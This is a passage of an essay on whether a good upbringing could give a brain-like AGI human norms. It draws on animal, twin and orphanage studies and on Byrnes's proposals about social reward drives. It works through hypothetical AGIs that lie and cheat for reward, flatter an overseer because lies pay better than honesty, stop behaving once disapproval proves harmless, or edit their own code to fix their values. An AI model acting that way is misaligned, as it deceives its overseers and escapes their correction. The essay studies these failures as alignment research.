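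Speech may also have been an unfair test, because chimpanzees have little control over their voices, so later researchers used sign language. Tatu, a chimpanzee whom people raised like a human child from three days old, had about 135 signs at age five, according to *Sign Language Studies with Chimpanzees in Sanctuary*. Gua had learned no words, but a five-year-old child knows thousands.

Upbringing affects how much apes copy people. Subiaul (2016), in *What's Special about Human Imitation*, describes an experiment in which human-raised apes copied many familiar actions, such as spinning an object, while other apes failed to copy most of them. Children aged two and a half were still almost twice as accurate as the human-raised apes. Across the studies he reviews, human-raised apes remained poor at copying new actions, even after special training in imitation. Subiaul thinks that people have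 evolved mechanisms for copying new actions that apes lack. But *Learning from communication versus observation in great apes* mentions human-raised young chimpanzees and orangutans that imitated actions without any reward, and suggests that they may have wanted to imitate for its own sake. If so, being raised by humans can bring out a motive that other apes seldom show. Apes are social animals, though, and a machine without social drives might have no such motive to bring out.

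### Wolves and dogs

Dogs descend from wolves, so the two are much closer relatives than chimpanzees and people. *Attachment to humans* (Topál, Gácsi and colleagues, 2005) compared hand-raised wolves, hand-raised dogs and ordinary pet dogs. According to Hall, the animals were 16 weeks old, and the test was a version of the Strange Situation, which psychologists use to study infants' attachment by watching how they behave as a parent and a stranger come and go. Both groups of dogs responded more to their owner than to the stranger, while the wolves did not. Hand-raising made little difference to the dogs. The researchers concluded that domestication had changed the genes behind attachment.

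Later results from the same research programme in Budapest complicate this. AAHA's *Wolves raised like dogs can develop attachments to people* (2017) reports two further experiments in which hand-raised wolves seemed to become attached to the people who raised them. Gizmodo quotes the researchers as saying that the wolves were attached without a sense of dependence. So the first test may have missed an attachment that wolves show differently or form later.

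Vet Candy's *Comparing the controllability of young hand-raised wolves and dogs* describes 16 wolves and 11 dogs that spent 22 to 24 hours a day with their human caregivers from before their eyes opened. When researchers tested them between the ages of 3 and 24 weeks, for instance by brushing their hair, the wolves were harder to manage. This is good evidence that the same upbringing can affect closely related animals differently. It isn't evidence about norms, since a dog may tolerate brushing without any idea that it should.

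### Fearful and fearless children

Research on children's temperament bears more directly on conscience. In the 1990s the psychologist Grazyna Kochanska followed about a hundred children in Iowa from toddlerhood to the age of five. Her team rated how fearful the toddlers were when they met strange people and objects, and observed how their mothers got them to do things. Later the researchers tested the children's consciences, partly by leaving them alone with a game that was almost impossible to win without cheating.

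Among fearful children, those whose mothers used gentle discipline, with little force or threat, tended to develop stronger consciences. Gentle discipline made no clear difference among fearless children, but those who were securely attached to responsive mothers tended to have stronger consciences. Kochanska's explanation is that a fearful child already feels uneasy after doing wrong, so a mild reproach is enough for the child to internalize the rule. A fearless child feels little unease and needs a different reason to behave, such as wanting to cooperate with a parent they like.

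This fits Yudkowsky's argument well, because the same discipline had different effects depending on the child's temperament. But Kochanska didn't assign children to mothers. A cooperative mother may pass on genes for cooperativeness as well as being responsive, and mothers also adapt to the children they have. The children were also much more alike than Gua and Donald. Even the fearless ones apparently cared about their mothers, which gave them a second route to conscience. A learner that didn't fear disapproval or want affection would have neither route.

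### How much do families change?

Twin studies can separate the effects of genes and families better than Kochanska's design. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds normally grow up together. Suppose genes account for a fraction *a* of the differences between people in some trait, and the shared environment for a fraction *c*. Identical twins' scores should then correlate at *a* + *c*, and fraternal twins' scores at *a*/2 + *c*. Doubling the fraternal correlation and subtracting the identical one gives *c*.

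Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues combined virtually all the twin studies published between 1958 and 2012, covering 17,804 traits, in *Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (2015). The average correlation was 0.64 for identical twins and 0.34 for fraternal twins. The share of variation due to shared environment, *c*, is therefore 2 × 0.34 − 0.64, or 0.04, and the share due to genes, *a*, is 0.60. The remaining 0.36 comes from measurement error and the non-genetic influences that make twins in the same home different.

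The studies' own estimates of *c* averaged 0.17. Polderman and colleagues explain that researchers usually include a shared environment in their model only when the correlations suggest there is one, which raises the average. But some genes only have effects in combination, which makes identical twins especially alike and lowers the 0.04. Byrnes, in *Heritability* (2025), notes that adoption studies avoid this problem and also usually find the adoptive home has little effect on adult personality.

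The averages include height and eye disease, so they are a poor guide to norms. For traits Polderman and colleagues class as social values, the studies' estimates of *c* averaged 0.27. The correlations for conduct disorder, religion and education also suggested a substantial effect of shared environment. Byrnes cites research showing that upbringing strongly affects which religion and political party people belong to, but not how liberal or conservative they are. He also cites a 2020 adoption study in which the home had about as much influence as genes on whether people went to college. He thinks this is because most people decide about college while still living with their parents.

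Even if *c* is only 0.04, a home one standard deviation better than average raises the trait by 0.2 standard deviations (the square root of 0.04). That wouldn't make a bully kind, but it could matter to the people the bully meets.

### Why this doesn't make culture unimportant

Twin studies measure how much of the existing variation comes from differences between homes. If every home in a country teaches children not to steal, the lesson may have a large effect and still contribute nothing to *c*.

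Suppose two countries each score their citizens on how faithfully they queue. One teaches every child to queue and averages 80, while the other teaches none of them and averages 40, and genes have nothing to do with the gap. Within each country, the scores have a variance of 100 and the shared environment accounts for 4% of it, so a twin study in either would find a *c* of 0.04. If researchers mixed equal numbers of twins from both, the gap would add 20², or 400, to the variance. As Barlow (2019) points out, twins' shared environment includes the nation they live in, so *c* would rise to 404/500, or about 0.81, even though nobody's upbringing had changed. Slate Star Codex's *Non-Shared Environment Doesn't Just Mean Schools And Peers* (2016) makes the general point that the environment's share grows with the variety of environments in the sample.

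The samples in twin studies are not very varied. Of the studies that Polderman and colleagues combined, 34% used American twins, while 5% used twins from Asia, 0.5% from South America and 0.2% from Africa. Highly heritable traits can also change. Height is highly heritable, yet the average height of Japanese people rose by three to four inches in about thirty years after the Second World War, according to *How much variation in human behavior is due to variation in our genes?* (2021), on the blog Why Evolution Is True.

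Norms vary between societies. In 2001 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and others reported the results of a bargaining game in 15 small-scale societies. One player offers a share of some money to another, who can accept it or leave both with nothing. The average offer ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% in Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling village. These groups differ genetically as well as culturally, so the game can't separate the two influences. Rapid changes within one country are clearer evidence of culture's influence, because genes don't change that fast. Byrnes gives the example of breastfeeding, which most American women gave up within a generation in the mid-twentieth century.

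He doesn't take this as evidence that parents shape their children, since those women's own mothers had mostly breastfed. He thinks people choose how to live throughout their lives, partly by copying those they admire. If that is right, culture can have a strong influence even though parents have only a modest one, and culture's influence depends on people's drive to be like those they admire. Every twin in these studies had human drives, so the studies can't measure what those drives contribute or predict what a good home would do for a learner without them.

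### Children without families

Ordinary samples also contain very few badly neglected children. Stewart-Williams, a psychologist, says the finding of small family effects applies largely within the normal range, and he expects abuse and neglect to have an impact. The best test of this comes from Romania, where many children lived in state institutions. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah randomly assigned half of 136 institutionalized children, aged 6 to 31 months, to foster families. The others received the usual care. Because assignment was random, the two groups should not have differed genetically, on average.

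At three and a half, about half of the foster children had a secure attachment to their caregiver, compared with under a fifth of those in usual care and about two thirds of children who had never lived in an institution. At four and a half, the average IQ was 81 for the foster children, 73 for those in usual care and 109 for those who had never lived in an institution. At 12, boys who had gone to foster families showed fewer callous and unemotional traits than boys in usual care, but there was no such difference among girls. These traits, such as a lack of guilt, form part of psychopathy in adults. The benefit to boys seemed to come from caregivers responding when a child was distressed.

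So human drives are not enough by themselves. Infants are presumably born ready to become attached to someone, and many of the Romanian children had nobody who stayed long enough. The experiment can't show which part of family life made the difference, because the foster children gained a home, more attention and more conversation at once. It also compared family life with severe deprivation. A childhood in a data centre with no one to respond to it might badly damage a brain-like AGI with humanlike drives, and that would be a reason to take its upbringing seriously. But the Romanian results give no particular reason to expect a foster family to help an AGI without those drives.

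### Would the effects last?

Byrnes gives another reason to doubt that upbringing would be enough. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), he favors the view that people keep learning from reward and settle into whatever behavior suits their own reward function in their current surroundings, over the view that they learn habits in childhood and keep them for life. For example, a boy may learn to be quiet around his parents and boisterous with his friends, then learn to behave differently again when he gets a job.

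He argues that even during childhood, parents control little of the reward. A child who enjoys defiant thoughts might get a small reward from them 3,000 times a day, at the moment of each thought. Parents can't see these thoughts. They might praise the child a few times a day, sometimes just after the child has got away with something, and the child may not even like being praised.

Byrnes's main evidence is that the effects of parenting tend to fade once children grow up. Polderman and colleagues found that the estimated effect of shared environment falls after adolescence, but so does that of genes. Adults may therefore differ more from one another simply because more has happened to them, whether or not they are moving towards what suits their drives. Some early habits also last, and Byrnes himself gives regional accents and childhood phobias as examples.

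*Heritability* explains some of the exceptions. A child who grows up in Churubusco, a tiny town in Indiana, is far more likely than other Americans to live there as an adult, because most people never consider it. Parents can pass on an unusual hobby in the same way. But dishonesty occurs to everyone regardless of upbringing, and by adulthood everyone has tried it and found out how it feels. So an upbringing can give a learner good ideas it might never have had, but it can't prevent the learner from thinking of obvious bad ones.

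In January 2026 Byrnes revised how he applies this argument to brain-like AGI. Developers can choose the machine's early experiences, but it will eventually act and keep learning in a world they don't control. As a starting point, he suggests that developers mostly ignore the childhood environment and expect the machine's reward function and the real world to determine how it ends up. If its drives are like the selfish planner's, a good childhood would only delay its selfishness.

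Byrnes calls this starting point oversimplified. People from very different cultures end up with different ideas of a good life. They might drift away from these ideas if they lived forever, but human lives are finite. One reader of his 2023 essay made a related objection, that there are so many possible ways to live that early experience can determine which ones a person ever tries. Byrnes also expects an AGI to take irreversible actions quickly, so it might have less time to drift than a person. It might also make its early desires permanent, since code is easier to edit than a brain.

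The selfish planner learns to mind disapproval while it depends on people, and stops queuing once disapproval has proved harmless seven times. If it edited its own code after the fifth time so that its penalty for disapproval could never shrink again, it would keep queuing under the same conditions.

A planner would need a reason to make that edit. If it merely found disapproval unpleasant, it might prefer to delete the penalty, but if it had come to care about the people in the queue, it might want to protect that concern from fading. Either edit could be permanent. The planner could also make a mistake permanent if it had learned a concept of fairness that matched the human one in every case so far, and fixed that concept in place before anyone noticed the difference.

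## Which built-in drives would let an upbringing work, and how would it be carried out?

A planner would edit its own code to protect its concern for other people only if it already had that concern. The social planner in the ice-cream queue was given a penalty of 6 for disapproval, but in a real machine somebody would have to write the code that produces such a penalty. According to *Asterisk*, AI researchers know a great deal about how to design networks and make them learn from errors, but have hardly explored which rewards to train them with.

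Byrnes tries to fill part of this gap in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). He imagines that a team has built a brain-like AGI, found that it lies and cheats whenever this brings more reward, and asked him what reward function to write instead. He would start from the innate drives that make people care about one another and leave out those behind teenage angst and bloodlust. He thinks humanity would probably go extinct in this situation, and he expects even his favourite version of the plan to fail.

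### The labelling problem

If the team wants to penalise the planner whenever someone is displeased with it, they face the same problem as the engineers who wanted to reward kindness, because the reward code can't pick out a concept that the planner learns later. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes compares a learned world model to a vast list of unlabelled entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184".

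The team could write code that detects something simpler, such as a frown. The planner would then get a penalty for walking past a poster of a frowning man, but not for reading a polite letter of complaint. It could also avoid the penalty by never looking at anyone's face.

Knowing roughly which part of the world model deals with people wouldn't help much either. Byrnes compares Jun telling you that Xiu thinks you're cute with Jun telling you that Fang does. The two messages contain the same kinds of data, yet they may feel completely different.

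### Using one's own feelings to read other people's

Byrnes's proposed solution starts with the brain's own feelings, the one group of concepts it can easily label. When a person is in pain, the steering subsystem (the hypothalamus and brainstem, which produce reward) already has the pain signal. One of the learned predictors that connect the cortex to the steering subsystem can therefore learn which cortical pattern goes with pain. Byrnes thinks the brain then uses the same predictors on other people, roughly as follows.

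1. Innate detectors respond to faces, voices and a human way of walking, and switch on a signal that means "I am thinking about a person". With experience, the thought of an absent friend can switch it on too.
2. For a fraction of a second, this signal cuts off the brain's model of its own feelings from what its body is actually feeling.
3. Without input from the body, the model settles into whatever fits the rest of the current thought. If the thought is about Zoe, and Zoe looks stressed, the pattern for stress becomes active.
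4. The predictor that learned to recognise the brain's own stress responds to this pattern. Because the "person" signal is on, the steering subsystem treats the response as information about Zoe.
5. The steering subsystem converts Zoe's apparent pleasure or displeasure into reward. If she counts as a friend, her pleasure is rewarding, and if she counts as an enemy, her displeasure is. The reward is larger if dealing with her feels important, which the brain registers as a jump in physiological arousal.

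The predictor must not learn during these moments. If it did, it would soon stop responding to the stress pattern, because the pattern would repeatedly be active while its own body was calm.

On this theory, social drives can respond only to what other people seem to feel. If you imagine that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, your steering subsystem can't respond to the thought, because it has no signal for saxophones. It has none for honesty or fairness either. An engineer who copied the circuit into an AGI could make people's feelings about a lie rewarding or unpleasant to it, but not the lie itself.

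The theory also means that the social planner's penalty would vary with the planner's arousal. Suppose pushing into a queue displeases the people in it by 2 units, and arousal multiplies this by 3 if they seem important and by 1 if they don't. Queuing scores 5, and pushing in scores 8 before the penalty.

| How the planner regards the people in the queue | Effect of their displeasure | Score for pushing in |
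|---|---|---|
| Important friends | −6 | 2 |
| Unimportant friends | −2 | 6 |
| Important enemies | +6 | 14 |

The planner waits its turn only if the others are important friends. Byrnes would fix the setting permanently at "friend" so that the machine never treats anyone as an enemy. He worries that a machine that reads other people's feelings through its own might then fail to recognise spite, because it had never felt any. It might need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

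The same circuit produces two drives that Byrnes wants to use. Sympathy Reward is pleasure at a friend's pleasure and displeasure at a friend's suffering. Approval Reward is the special case in which the friend is thinking about you. According to Byrnes, it arises because the circuit is most active at moments such as when Zoe makes eye contact or walks up and says "hey", when she has your attention and is also thinking about you. Over many such moments, you come to want Zoe to be pleased with you in particular.

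He thinks an AGI would need both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. An AGI with only Sympathy Reward would want people to feel as much pleasure as possible, and might strap everybody to tables and put them on heroin drips. Approval Reward would discourage this by making the AGI care about what people think of its conduct, including whether it respects their wishes.

It is uncertain how much of this is true of human brains. Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the learned predictors, but describes his account of particular social drives as speculative and "oversimplified at best". A preprint version from May 2026 still has "a sketch" in its title. He doesn't know where the neurons that distinguish friends from enemies are. He mentions an experiment in which rats freed trapped companions only if they felt friendly towards them, but points out that rats might just enjoy hearing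 a happy squeak. The theory could be wrong about people and still be useful for engineering, as long as a machine built this way would work. But we could then infer much less from human behaviour about how the machine would turn out.

### From approval to pride

Approval Reward makes people want to follow the norms of those they look up to. Thirteen-year-olds, for example, copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. The norms can be anything, and in *Social drives 2* (2025) Byrnes lists honesty, ruthlessness, skateboarding and rigorous philosophy as possibilities. This much explains good behaviour in company, but someone who has internalized a norm also follows it in private.

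Byrnes's explanation of why people behave well in private depends on people being able to get reward just by thinking. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he gives the example of a big spider, which is still unpleasant after you close your eyes because you know it is nearby. Learned predictors feed into the reward function, and they respond to the thought of the spider as they would to the sight of it.

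Suppose a girl admires her cousin, who values honesty. When the girl owns up to breaking a window, her cousin's praise feels good. Imagining the praise also feels good, though less so, and she can do it whenever she likes. Byrnes suspects that most people do this perhaps 10,000 times a day, usually without noticing. He thinks this pleasure is what we call pride.

Pride affects which desires people regard as their own. Someone whose friends admire solitary walks and look down on reading will tend to see the urge to stay in bed with a book as a weakness, but might see restlessness as the weakness if those friends were bookish. Byrnes thinks people use willpower to support the desires they are proud of, and would strengthen those desires if they could edit their minds. If a brain-like AGI worked the same way, pride could give it a reason to protect its dislike of disapproval instead of deleting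 it.

One reader doubted that Approval Reward could explain why people punish those who break norms, because punishing a liar shows others that you value honesty only if they already know that people punish what they dislike. Something else must therefore have started the practice. Byrnes replied that ordinary conflicts of interest could start it. If Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth argues for sushi, Alice gets angry because Beth may spoil her evening. People learn from many such quarrels that anger shows what someone cares about. After that, getting angry at a liar is a way to impress anyone who values honesty. This explanation would also fit the three-year-olds who told off Max the puppet, though they might have been copying adults who had told them off.

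The UCSB Center for Evolutionary Psychology has a rival theory that pride is a separate evolved system. On this theory, pride motivates people to do things that will make others value them, provided they don't have to give up too much, and to let others know what they have done. If that is right, a machine with only Byrnes's circuit might enjoy praise without developing anything like human pride.

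### When the caregiver leaves

*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) used a simulation to test whether a value learned from approval can persist after the person who gave the approval is gone. The learner moved around a grid of 25 squares with three obstacles. Each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045. A simulated caregiver gave the learner a reward of 0.4 whenever it reached a green square, and nothing else gave it any reward.

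If the green square is four steps away, going there scores 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22. The learner became very good at getting there. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver left, so the same trip scored −0.18 while staying put scored 0. The learner soon stopped going to the green square, much as the selfish planner stopped queuing once disapproval became harmless.

Another learner had an extra neural network that stored the caregiver's rewards and learned to predict them from the learner's situation and action. After the caregiver left, the network's predictions replaced the missing rewards. This learner kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

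The researchers also tested whether the value would carry over to harder grids. They trained learners on grids with one obstacle, then removed the caregiver and moved the learners to grids with five. Learners that could keep practising with the internal rewards did significantly better than learners that had stopped learning. They did not differ significantly from learners that still had a real caregiver, but with only ten runs of each kind, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The value probably carried over because the extra network only has to judge one step at a time, which transfers to a new grid more easily than a whole plan for getting somewhere.

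In a version about helping, a boulder blocked another player's way to the green square. The caregiver rewarded the learner when the other player got there, so the learner had to pick up and move the boulder. After the caregiver left, the learner with the extra network kept helping on new grids, while the learner without it stopped.

Internalization could also go wrong. When the researchers trained the extra network on a twelfth of the usual data, the learner's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the learner reached the green square less often. It had learned to collect internal reward by going round in loops. Similarly, a child who only half understood what its parents wanted might come to take great pride in the wrong behavior.

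These results are encouraging, but the researchers had built in much of what a brain-like AGI would need. The learner received approval as a number through a separate channel, so it had no labelling problem, and its designers had made that number rewarding from the start. The extra network also learned only from rewards stored while the caregiver was there. If it had kept learning after the caregiver left, it would presumably have learned that reaching the green square no longer brought approval, and its predictions would have shrunk towards zero. The experiment shows that an internalized value can last if the designers prevent later experience from correcting it.

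It also can't show exactly what the learner came to value. In every helping game, the other player wanted to reach the green square, so a learner that cared about the other player's success would have behaved the same way as one that only cared about having a player on that square. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner raise a related problem. A human caregiver would more naturally praise the learner for moving the boulder, and this learner would then conclude that moving boulders was the goal.

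Byrnes's 2026 notes describe a hard choice about whether to protect a value from correction in an AGI that keeps learning. If developers keep updating the AGI's reactions with new feedback, the world will eventually change so much that the feedback no longer tracks what they intended. If they stop, the AGI's ideas will keep changing until the old reactions no longer mean what they did. Byrnes finds both options unacceptable but leans towards continued updating, because people already live that way. He hopes the AGI itself would look ahead and protect the values that matter to it.

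### Families, simulated worlds and video

In 2017, David Jilk and colleagues proposed raising a brain-like AGI in a loving human family. They would first find out how human social instincts work and build them in, which avoids the usual objection that a good home isn't enough without the right drives. Byrnes thinks this would probably work as an upbringing, but he doubts that it is necessary or practical.

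Jacob Cannell suggested in 2022 that developers should test brain-like AGIs in simulated worlds. The AGIs would grow up there without knowing about computers or suspecting that their world was a simulation. Developers could watch how the AGIs treated one another and abandon designs that turned out selfish. This would be much safer than testing them in the real world, and developers could repeat the tests as often as they liked. But an AGI that had been kind to its simulated neighbours might not be kind to people outside, especially after learning that they had raised it in a simulation. It also couldn't have read most human writing, since too many modern books would reveal that computers and simulations exist.

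Byrnes suggests an AGI could get most of its upbringing by watching video, because developers can speed it up. Silicon chips switch about ten million times faster than neurons. Even if engineers were 10,000 times worse than the brain at making many parts work at once, the AGI would think 1,000 times faster than a person. Byrnes says the real figure could be much lower or higher.

An AGI running at 1,000 times human speed would get 20 years of experience in just over seven days. People can't talk any faster, though, so 3,000 hours of live conversation would take 125 days, even if they worked in shifts around the clock. If someone paused for five seconds before answering, it would be like a person waiting 83 minutes. Ten copies of the AGI could talk to ten people at once and finish in 12.5 days, provided that engineers could merge what the copies had learned. Byrnes thinks they probably could,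 though the AGI might learn a little less this way because later conversations couldn't build on earlier ones.

The difference matters more if developers have to start again several times. Twenty successive attempts would take about five months with video alone, and almost seven years if each included 3,000 hours of conversation. With ten copies, the conversation would take about eight months. A careful team might lose its lead to one that had decided conversation was unnecessary.

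According to the 2026 notes, however, watching YouTube could give an AGI Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, since nobody in a video is reacting to the AGI. For Approval Reward, it would need people to talk to it, for example by asking it to solve a problem and saying "great!" when it did. The drive most closely connected with following norms therefore requires the slow part of the upbringing, and nobody knows how many hours that would take.

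For any of this to work, the reward code would have to recognise human feelings. Byrnes considers giving the AGI humanlike emotions, so that it could read people's feelings the way he thinks the brain does. He leans towards letting it watch a lot of video and then having engineers label the patterns in its world model that stand for emotions. Either method would benefit from a detailed theory of human emotions, which nobody has. Recognising that a person is present should be much easier, because good software for detecting faces and speech already exists.

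Developers might also be able to choose the AGI's role models by labelling people in videos as worth admiring or not, whereas parents can only hope that their teenager admires the right people. Byrnes based this suggestion on his older essay *Valence & Liking / Admiring*. In June 2026 he added a note to that essay saying that very little of it still seemed worth reading. He used to think that people want approval from those they admire. He now thinks they want it from those whose reactions feel important, whether or not they admire them. He keeps the practical idea in his 2026 notes, where software that recognises particular people would determine whose approval counts.

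### Whom would it care about?

People's detectors for other people are imperfect. They reliably respond to family members and not to bacteria, but whether people care about flies depends on the person and the culture. An AGI with badly tuned detectors might be as indifferent to people as most of us are to bacteria. Or it might spend resources that people need on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes would tune the AGI to care about people specifically, and rely on people's concern for animals to protect animals.

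Sympathy Reward also gives the learner a motive not to use its detectors, so good detectors wouldn't solve the whole problem. Suppose a friend's suffering lowers an AGI's reward by 6, and the effort of helping would lower it by 5. Helping would leave the AGI 1 better off, but looking away would leave it 6 better off by avoiding the same loss without any effort. *Social drives 1* describes several other ways people avoid feeling sympathy, such as deciding that the sufferer is an enemy, doesn't matter, or is really doing fine.

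Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people don't always look away. He thinks Approval Reward is part of the reason, since people like to think of themselves as compassionate. In the example, the AGI would help if the pride it took in helping was worth more than 5. So sympathy may depend on pride even when it seems to work by itself.

Sympathy could also be too strong. Byrnes worries that an AGI that wanted people to feel pleasure, but also wanted to respect their norms, might gradually change the norms until everyone accepted a life of drugged bliss. He replies that an AGI with enough foresight would notice where this was heading and object. He also argues that very strong sympathy would override everything else and very weak sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between should be useful without being overwhelming. But a drive too weak to override a norm today could still be strong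 enough to change it gradually over a century. Byrnes accepts that his argument isn't conclusive and that nobody knows how strong the drive should be.

### Would it behave well if nobody could catch it?

Approval Reward might keep people honest only because there is always some chance of getting caught. Byrnes argues both sides of this in the 2026 notes. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligent AGI could think of lies that nobody could discover, so it might never imagine this.

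He replies that he feels uneasy about lying even when the other person wouldn't much mind, and that he hardly minds disagreeing with people in public when he is sure he is right, even if they will think less of him. So he seems to care about being honest and correct, not just about avoiding disapproval. People can also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. Nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character into liking them, so this kind of pride doesn't lead to manipulation as an ordinary wish for admiration might.

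*Social drives 2* adds that the feeling doesn't vanish as soon as someone knows they are safe. A person sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may stay anxious even if they are certain it can't get out. Similarly, someone who is sure that a friend will never find out may still feel bad about deceiving him. But Byrnes claims this only for the short term. The person on the box would probably calm down after a few weeks.

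Power may weaken the drive in another way, if Byrnes is right that approval matters more when it comes from people who seem important. He mentions that his nine-year-old son craves his parents' approval but didn't care that a four-year-old idolised him. A very powerful AGI might come to care that little about anyone's approval. In the queue example, this would reduce the planner's penalty from 6 to 2, so it would push in even if everybody was watching. Engineers could try to prevent this by keeping people's apparent importance to the AGI constant, regardless of what they can do to it.

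Byrnes concludes that some motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way. The evidence is thin, consisting largely of his introspection and the example of Lee Kuan Yew, who he thinks stayed fairly humble through decades of power in Singapore. But Lee still had colleagues and voters whose reactions could affect him.

### Two routes to a virtue

Byrnes distinguishes two ways someone might come to take pride in a trait, which he calls "person-first" and "desire-first". Suppose Bob becomes a proud wine connoisseur. He may have done so because his friends and favourite celebrities admire people who know about wine, which is the person-first route. Or he may have loved the taste and become proud as a result, which is the desire-first route. Most real cases probably involve both.

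Developers who take the person-first route can choose whose approval the AGI finds rewarding, but not what it learns to do to get that approval. Suppose they choose an honest man, Hugh, who asks the AGI 100 questions, and in 30 cases he won't like the true answer. He gives 1 point for an answer he likes and takes away 1 for an answer he doesn't. An honest AGI gets 70 − 30 = 40 points. A flattering one lies in the 30 awkward cases. If Hugh catches 3 of the lies and takes away 5 points for each, it gets 97 − 15 = 82.

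Hugh would have to catch more than 10 of the 30 lies for honesty to earn the AGI more reward than lying. Even then, the clumsy lies would be the easiest to catch, so the AGI might learn to lie more skilfully. The answers Hugh rewards all come across well to him, but some of them are false.

Byrnes expects the AGI to discover flattery before it learns to be honest. This would defeat a plan developers might hope to use, which is to stop updating its reactions once it is honest but before it discovers flattery. During a conversation, the AGI constantly predicts how the other person will react, and that reaction depends on how honest it seems. Whether it is actually honest may make no difference until much later, if ever. He thinks the AGI would end up with something like an ordinary hunger for status and would readily lie and cheat to satisfy it.

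He therefore prefers the desire-first route. Engineers would make the AGI find confusion unpleasant and understanding delightful. It would then find clear, truthful explainers exciting and come to admire them, as Bob might come to admire other wine lovers. Approval Reward would make it want to be someone those explainers would approve of. It would take pride in working out what is true and telling people, even if they didn't want to hear it. Byrnes thinks this is roughly how he became so scrupulous about honesty, and he admits that the idea appeals to him partly because it is familiar.

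He also describes a more direct way for a private pleasure to become a social one. An eight-year-old he knows begs an adult to watch him beat the final boss of a video game. The adult watches, but says both before and after that he doesn't care, then walks off. The boy thanks him, beaming. The boy's excitement has somehow become attached to the idea of the adult watching. An AGI that loved understanding things might enjoy sharing its discoveries in the same way.

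This could easily fail in a cleverer learner. If the boy is happy because he wrongly believes that the adult enjoyed it too, an AGI would soon correct the belief and lose the pleasure. Byrnes used to think such mistakes explained these cases. He now suspects that they come from some kind of cross-talk between thoughts, which greater intelligence might not remove, but he hasn't worked out the details.

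Love of understanding is also a weak safeguard by itself. Byrnes notes that any agent with goals will want to avoid confusion, because confused agents make mistakes. A fraudster, for example, may be fascinated by how markets work. The AGI would be safer if it also wanted other people to understand, but this is the step Byrnes is least sure how to produce. Data on whether unusually curious people are also unusually honest would help. Byrnes gives none, but he plans to study personality research to learn how differences in innate drives lead to different adult characters.

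He admits that nobody who understood algorithms but had never met a human would design an honest machine this way. He finds this alarming but also encouraging, because there may be simpler methods that people haven't thought of. For example, he suggests that programmers, unlike parents, might be able to look inside the AGI and intervene there.

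## Could engineers attach motivation directly to a concept learned from reading?

A brain-like AGI's values would be numbers in a computer, so engineers might be able to edit them directly, which parents can't do with a child's values. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023), Byrnes described a plan to let the AGI learn from human language until it had the concept "human flourishing", then edit its values so that it found this concept extremely attractive. He didn't know whether this would lead to a good future, but he called it the least bad plan he had if somebody published a working design tomorrow.

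Under the plan, engineers would wait until the AGI had learned the concept of flourishing and then label that concept themselves. They would not need to write, in advance, reward code that could recognise flourishing.

### Falling in love with the moon

Byrnes asks readers to imagine that the person they admire most tells them the moon is the best thing there is, and that this makes an enormous impression on them. Those readers might start gazing at the moon, collecting moon-themed trading cards and volunteering as astronauts. If a supervillain planned to blow up the moon, they would try hard to stop him. Nobody would have to teach them each of these desires separately.

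Byrnes explains this with a simple model in which the valence of a thought is a weighted average of the valences of its parts. The weights depend on what the thinker is paying attention to. Suppose someone thinks about buying a poster of the moon. Half of the thought is about the moon, which has a valence of 0. A fifth is about having something on the wall, which has a valence of 1, and the rest is about spending money, which has a valence of −2. The thought scores 0 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so the person drops it. If the moon's valence rises to 10, the same thought scores 5 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 4.6, and the person buys the poster.

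The thought of blowing up the moon also involves the moon, so the simple average would make it attractive too. Byrnes thinks the brain treats this thought as a sequence, in which the moon is there and then gone, and responds to the drop in value. He leaves the details open, although the plan depends on them, because an AGI that used only the average might like the idea of ending human flourishing as much as the idea of promoting it.

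A plan can be good because someone can carry it out, but the moon is not something anyone can carry out, so it is odd to call it good. Byrnes doubts that a cleverer thinker would stop loving the moon for that reason. If you tell someone to put pebbles in their ears, they will keep asking why until you mention something that simply appeals to them. Likewise, a clever moon-lover could see that loving the moon makes little sense and still have only valences to decide with.

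### Finding the right pattern

For an AGI, the plan would go roughly like this.

1. The AGI learns from text and video until it understands what people mean by "human flourishing".
2. Engineers record which activity appears inside it when, for example, somebody in a YouTube video says those words.
3. They check this pattern by studying when else it is active and what it connects to.
4. They give the pattern a very high valence, and perhaps set the valence of everything else to zero.

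In a later description, Byrnes adds that engineers would change the learning code so that this desire could never fade and no other desire could become as strong. Otherwise later rewards might wear it away, as they wore away the selfish planner's dislike of disapproval.

The second step can easily pick out the wrong concept. When a character says "human flourishing", the AGI's concept of flourishing is active, but so is its concept of a person saying those words. Suppose 30% of the AGI's thought about running a free clinic concerns flourishing, and 80% of its thought about making a certain video concerns people saying those words. Engineers then give a valence of 10 to one of the two concepts and zero to everything else.

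| Plan | Engineers edited "human flourishing" | Engineers edited "someone saying the words" |
|---|---|---|
| Run a free clinic | 3 | 0 |
| Film people saying "human flourishing" | 0 | 8 |

Engineers could catch this mistake by showing the AGI a thriving village where nobody uses the phrase, and then someone reading the phrase aloud from a dictionary. They would have much more trouble telling two concepts apart if every film they could find fit both or neither.

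The target also has to be something the AGI thinks of as a single concept. A reader suggested increasing the total subjective utility of all sentient beings, weighted by how conscious they are. Byrnes replied that this sounded good but was a complicated thought with several steps, so there would be no single pattern to edit. He also rejected "coherent extrapolated volition", which is Yudkowsky's term for roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. Byrnes has no idea what that would look like in practice, and the things most like it in his mind are philosophical blog posts.

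Engineers can't give an AGI a complicated goal just by describing it in English because, as *Foom & Doom 2* points out, reward functions are written in code, not natural language. The AGI would understand the description, but that understanding wouldn't give the idea any valence.

### Why "I am being helpful" is harder to find

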